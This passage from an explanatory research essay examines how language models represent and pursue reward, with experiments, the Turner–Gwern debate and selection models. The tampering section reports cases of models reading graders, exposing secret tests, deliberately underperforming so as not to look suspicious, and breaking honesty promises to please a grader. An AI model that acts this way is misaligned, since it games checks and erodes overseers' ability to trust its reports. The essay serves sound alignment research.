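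The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the activations from a small number of active features, which are often easier to interpret than single units. One feature partway through the model had a correlation of 0.58 with the algorithm's prediction error and jumped when the points or the layout changed unexpectedly.

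To test whether the model uses the error feature, the researchers set it to zero while the model played. The model then earned fewer points, and its choices looked less like those of the learning algorithm. Switching off the feature least related to prediction errors did not make the choices look less like the algorithm's. When the researchers held the error feature at a strongly negative level, later layers carried less information about value. The feature therefore contributes to the model's choices. Llama acquired it without reinforcement learning, since its developers had trained this version only to predict text.

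Two further results suggest that the feature is part of a general way of learning from sequences. In one experiment, the model read the moves and rewards of an artificial agent in a grid and had to predict the agent's next move. Randomizing or removing the rewards made its predictions worse. Reversing their signs did less harm than removing them, as we would expect if the rewards serve as landmarks that are informative with either sign. In another experiment, the model read words generated by a random walk through a network, with no rewards. Some of its features again resembled prediction errors, this time about which words would come next. Switching off the feature that most resembled a prediction error reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, out of a possible 25%.

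Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) explicitly compare units in language models to dopamine neurons in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained small probes to predict, from a model's activations, whether it would solve a mathematics problem. Less than 1% of the units in a layer were enough for this prediction, and the researchers call these units value neurons. They call other units dopamine neurons because these track changes in the chance of success as the model works. One such unit peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

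The researchers set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75% to an average of 20% across four layers. Zeroing random units made almost no difference, and zeroing the value neurons in one layer hardly affected the recall of facts. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because some of the selected units may have unusually large activations, and removing such units could disrupt reasoning for reasons unrelated to value.

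These signals resemble dopamine in that they reflect expected success and the model computes them itself, without any score in its prompt. Their effect on behaviour is less clear from the experiments. Xu and colleagues used the dopamine neurons to choose among four possible next paragraphs, which raised average accuracy from 66% for a random choice to 72%, but a separate program read the signal and made the selection. To test whether the signal acts on the model as dopamine acts on a rat, someone would have to raise it artificially on an unsolved problem and see whether the model worked longer before giving up.

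### Reversing the reward

Kwon's reversed scores suggest a general test for any reward input. Freeze the weights, keep everything else in the input the same, and score one earlier action a first high and then low:

S(a) = log π(a | a scored high) − log π(a | a scored low)

If S is clearly positive, the score makes the agent more likely to choose actions that scored well. If S is close to zero, reversing the reward does not reverse the behaviour, so the reward input is not guiding it. This test is stricter than the frozen-weight test because it requires the behaviour to change in a particular direction.

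The Bayesian update for the two-button game passes the test completely. After pressing the left button once, the agent presses left again if it scored 1 and right if it scored 0. The recurrent agent that kept collecting hearts even though it lost points fails. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the last two rows of the replay table give S directly, because the prompts are identical apart from the reward. S is 0.114 per symbol for the worst attempt and 0.028 for the best, so the reward steers the model slightly.

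The test suits tasks where the model can't check the answers itself, such as the unseen abstracts and the bank's categories. If a prompt labels an obviously correct program as a failure, a capable model may be right to ignore the label, and an S near zero would then reflect good judgement about other evidence. Behaviour must also have room to move in both directions. The model that sorted bank questions started at 6%, so inverted feedback could remove its improvement but could hardly push it much lower.

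A positive S does not show whether the input informs the agent or motivates it, because the two-button update reverses perfectly even though it only tallies evidence. Telling the two apart requires a measure of effort, which in a language model could be how long the model works before it answers or how often it declines to try.

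## Whether an agent that sees reward comes to pursue it

Reward can inform or motivate an agent, but it could also become something the agent tries to obtain. Such an agent might prefer a high score to doing the work the score is meant to measure. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that standard reinforcement learning does not usually produce such agents. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that meta-reinforcement learning can produce them, even when its outer loop is an ordinary policy-gradient method.

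### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather have the reward than the pizza. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without any internal representation of reward.

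In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of their environment, such as REINFORCE. In these methods reward scales the update, and the update strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of view, grab it". The update can't strengthen computations about the button, because the network wasn't doing any. We also wouldn't expect the robot to start tidying for the sake of blue walls if the room happened to have them, and Turner asks why thoughts about reward should be any more likely to arise early in training.

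Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not specifically favour agents that want reward. If reward comes exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, training selects just as strongly for getting rubbish into the bin. Evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals that care mainly about doing so. Turner also expects that a robot that already cares about tidying and understands the button would avoid pressing it, because the resulting updates would make it care about the button instead. A robot might still press the button by accident early in training and learn to repeat this, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what the button does.

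Turner doesn't claim that reward can never become a goal. He thinks some people do care about reward for its own sake, and he expects capable agents to value it weakly, alongside other things. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked the effect of pretraining on language models. Such a model has already learned about rewards, graders and training from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur from the start, and updates can strengthen them like any others. He now says that the question has to be settled by evidence.

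### The swapped-arm bandit

Gwern objects that a policy gradient can train a network to run a second learning algorithm, and that this inner algorithm may optimize reward even if the outer one does not. His example is a game with two buttons, where only the left one gives reward.

The first network receives no input. It learns to press left and, like the one-weight network in the earlier two-button game, keeps pressing left after training stops and the buttons swap roles. More training would eventually teach it to press right, but only by slowly undoing what it had learned, and the next swap would cause the same problem. Gwern agrees with Turner that reward is not the target of this network.

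The second network is recurrent and receives its past rewards. After a swap, it presses left a few more times, perhaps five, and then abruptly switches to right, with its weights still frozen. Gwern explains this with the belief-state account, in which the network tracks the probability that the buttons have swapped.

We can work out where a number like five might come from. Suppose that the good button gives a reward on 80% of presses and the other on 20%, and that the network starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that left is still the good one. An unrewarded press on the left is four times as likely if the buttons have swapped, so each one divides the odds by 4. After four unrewarded presses, the odds are still about 4 to 1 in favour of left. After five, they are 1,000 to 1,024, and right becomes the better choice. If the good button always gave a reward, a single unrewarded press would show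 that the buttons had swapped.

Gwern concludes that the policy gradient has produced an algorithm that does optimize reward. He also gives the example of evolution, which cannot plan but produced people who can plan and who want to win when they play Go. This is compatible with Turner's point about evolution, since a process without goals can produce agents that have goals, and those goals can differ from what the process selected for.

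The example also requires that the recurrent network encountered swaps in training. The standard agent of Kirsch and colleagues also received its last reward as an input, but hearts were always good during its training, and it kept collecting them when they began to lose it points. If collecting hearts counts as its task, that agent chose the task without the reward.

### What the switch leaves open

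The switch shows that the recurrent network's behaviour depends on its reward input, but not that the network pursues that input. Suppose each point is a coin that drops into a tray, and the reward input reads 1 when a coin drops and 0 otherwise. The network may pursue coins and use the readings as evidence of where to find them, or it may pursue high readings. In training the coins and the readings always agree, so both kinds of network would make the same choices and receive the same updates.

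Gwern points out that a much simpler program could replace the trained network. It would add up the recent rewards, repeat the last press if the total was high enough, and otherwise change buttons. Like the network, this program would switch after a run of misses, but it has no model of the game, and we have little reason to say it wants anything.

The reward-reversal test also can't show whether a network pursues coins or readings, because both kinds of network should change buttons when the readings reverse.

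### An experiment to separate reward from outcome

To find out which one the network pursues, an experimenter has to let it raise the reading without getting a coin. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Give the network two inputs after each press: the reward reading and a view of the tray. Hide the reading in some training sessions and the tray in others, so that the network learns to use either one alone. Never let them disagree.
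2. Freeze the weights and add two new buttons. One sets the reading to 1 but drops no coin. The other drops a coin but leaves the reading at 0.
3. Make the network press each new button a few times, so that it has evidence of what they do, and then let it choose freely.

A network that pursues coins should settle on the button that drops them, while one that pursues readings should settle on the other.

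The network must be able to see the tray. Otherwise, the button that only raises the reading would look like one that always pays out coins, and even a network that pursues coins would press it. The new buttons must also stay out of training, because an outer loop that counted coins would train the network to avoid the false reading, and one that added up the readings would train the network to seek it. Neither result would show what a network comes to pursue when coins and readings have always agreed.

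Even a clear preference might arise only because one input is easier for the network to use than the other, as happened with Kuo and colleagues' agent when its payouts came in a different format. To rule this out, the experimenter would need to train several networks and swap the formats of the two inputs.

No published experiment appears to have run this test on a recurrent bandit agent. In a similar experiment by Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, mice poked a port when all they received was light that excited their dopamine cells. But dopamine also changes connections between neurons, so the light may have trained the mice to poke.

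In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small language model could raise its own reward, but only during training. After each answer, the program asked Qwen3.5-2B for a number from 0 to 9 and used that number as the answer's reward. The 60 runs produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, some produced strings of hyphenated words, and one praised its own draft as worth full marks. The program rewarded the model for naming a valid number, not a higher one, so training strengthened whatever kinds of answer the model happened to rate highly. The result fits Turner's account, and explaining it doesn't require any desire for high numbers. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and the model never had to choose between reward and a task.

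### Tampering with the reward

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. An agent that did this reliably at the expense of its task would meet Turner's definition. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, warn that a model which pursues its grader's approval might eventually try to seize the reward process. By a grader they mean the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They collect several cases from recent models:

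- Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.
- The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.
- Versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training searched for or read the grader itself in up to a third of samples on some tests.

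In these cases the models got information about the answers or the grader. None set its own score, which would have been closer to pressing the button in Turner's example. A model may also read a grading script to find out what a program has to do. The Mythos model's behaviour is the hardest to explain as simply maximising its score, because it gave up part of that score to avoid attention from anyone who might check.

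Cheating for reward does not by itself show that a model thinks about reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, which means working out what would earn high reward and acting on it. An agent in a boat-racing game that drove in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward process. Conversely, a model might consider cheating on its tests, conclude that a grader would catch it, and solve the problem honestly. That model is reward-seeking even though it behaves as intended.

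### Pursuing reward without a reward input

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model does not receive its score while it works. It may still have learned from text that graders exist, and training can strengthen any reasoning about what they reward. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They test for it by changing what the model believes about its grader.

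Such models are hard to identify because pleasing the grader and doing what the developers want usually lead to the same behaviour. The researchers therefore put the two in conflict. They train one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy gets documents with these preferences reversed. The documents describe only these preferences and not how other models behave, because the model might simply imitate that behaviour.

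The style might be whether a program builds a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. Let R(G₁, U₂) be the share of programs with comprehensions when the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and let R(G₂, U₁) be the share when the preferences are reversed. The measure is

Δ = logit R(G₁, U₂) − logit R(G₂, U₁)

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. This resembles the reward-reversal test, except that the experimenters reverse a belief about future reward instead of a past score. They also change the weights to do it. They could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

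Using two opposed authorities solves a problem the researchers met in early trials. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and started using comprehensions. Documents about the grader alone could mislead in the same way, since a model that had learned to please users might infer that users share the grader's preferences. With opposed authorities, the method correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

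Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader across 14 coding evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when neither authority was the grader.

They also tested whether the model would break an explicit promise to be honest in order to complete a task:

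| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The later version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The large change came when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it keep the promise. Its honesty in that condition therefore seems to have depended on what it thought would score well.

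In a separate experiment, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. This suggests that practising reward hacking can make a model more reward-seeking, although the two are different.

The o3 result is good evidence that a model can come to act on beliefs about reward without receiving reward as an input. However, it comes from one company's training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but did not find the effect. Differences between the models or their training might explain this, or the documents might have changed Olmo's beliefs less effectively. Meinke, one of the researchers on the o3 study, thinks models now become reward-seeking fairly consistently,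 but the Olmo result is a reason to doubt that this holds for every model.

It's also unclear whether the later o3 is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In the closest example, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number, so it chose reward over the task. But the researchers selected this example by hand, and Turner's definition requires a reliable preference. The researchers' own definition also covers models that try to satisfy a grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their weights. Meinke adds that a model may be trying to satisfy some form of oversight it imagines, without thinking of training reward at all.

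### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Turner's idea that reward strengthens computations leaves open which ones will win. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, draws on a model in which such computations gain or lose influence through selection. Other researchers have begun to calculate how this selection works. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for training that imitates successful attempts, it is

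change in a trait's share = Cov(trait, success) / average success rate

The covariance, Cov, is positive when attempts with the trait succeed more often than the rest. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of attempts. These succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, so the average success rate is 51%. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.009, and dividing by 0.51 gives an increase of 0.018. After one round of imitation, the model therefore reasons about its grader in 11.8% of attempts.

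Training can reinforce reasoning about the grader even if that reasoning does not cause the extra successes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulated a small policy in which each action had a hidden quality that determined its reward and a trait that did not affect reward. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and became rarer when the correlation was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, it could not spread. This supports both Turner's original argument that training cannot select for thoughts about reward in a network that never has them, and his later correction that pretraining can give a language model such thoughts before selection begins.

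Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training would favour an agent that reasons about reward over one that scores well without doing so. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

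Suppose, for example, that the available compute allows 10,000 training episodes. The skills specific to each task get 1,000 episodes of practice if there are 10 tasks, but only 10 episodes if there are 1,000 tasks. A habit of working out what the grader will reward could help in every task, so all 10,000 episodes could strengthen it in either case. Turner's essay had already noted that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward through many tasks at once.

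In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold reduction in its initial frequency multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

Training on varied tasks doesn't by itself explain why reward-seeking would beat other general strategies, since working out what the user wants is also useful in many tasks. If the grader always rewards what the user wants, a model that serves users will succeed as often as one that seeks reward, and selection won't favour either. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit. It might also be easier to learn. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal that leads to high-scoring behaviour without unnecessary reasoning. *Fitness-Seekers* also argues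 that several related goals are plausible for the same reasons, so a model that targets its grader may have a final aim other than reward.

### Pursuing reward and being energised by it

An agent pursues reward as a goal only if it represents reward, or whatever assigns it, and chooses actions for their expected effect on either. A motivational channel instead energises the agent, whatever its goal.

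Berke's rats began a trial sooner when they received half a second of extra dopamine. They were working for sugar pellets, and we don't need to suppose that they were trying to get dopamine. By contrast, the later version of o3 received no reward signal while it worked, but its belief about how a grader would score it changed its choice.

The two therefore need different tests. If an agent pursues reward, changing its beliefs about reward should change what it does, for example by leading it to keep a promise it would otherwise break. Raising an energising signal while the agent's beliefs stay fixed should make it work faster or persist longer at the same task. In the experiment with coins and readings, the experimenter could add bursts of high readings at random times and measure how quickly the network presses next. A network might speed up after these bursts and still choose coins over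 readings, or it might choose readings every time without changing its pace.

Effort alone would not distinguish them, because an agent that pursues reward has a reason to work harder when more reward is available. If a model learns that one problem is worth ten times as many points as the others, it may spend longer on that problem because the extra work could earn more points. As in the two-button game, a test for energising therefore needs a signal that does not predict what the agent's effort will earn, and the agent must have learned this.
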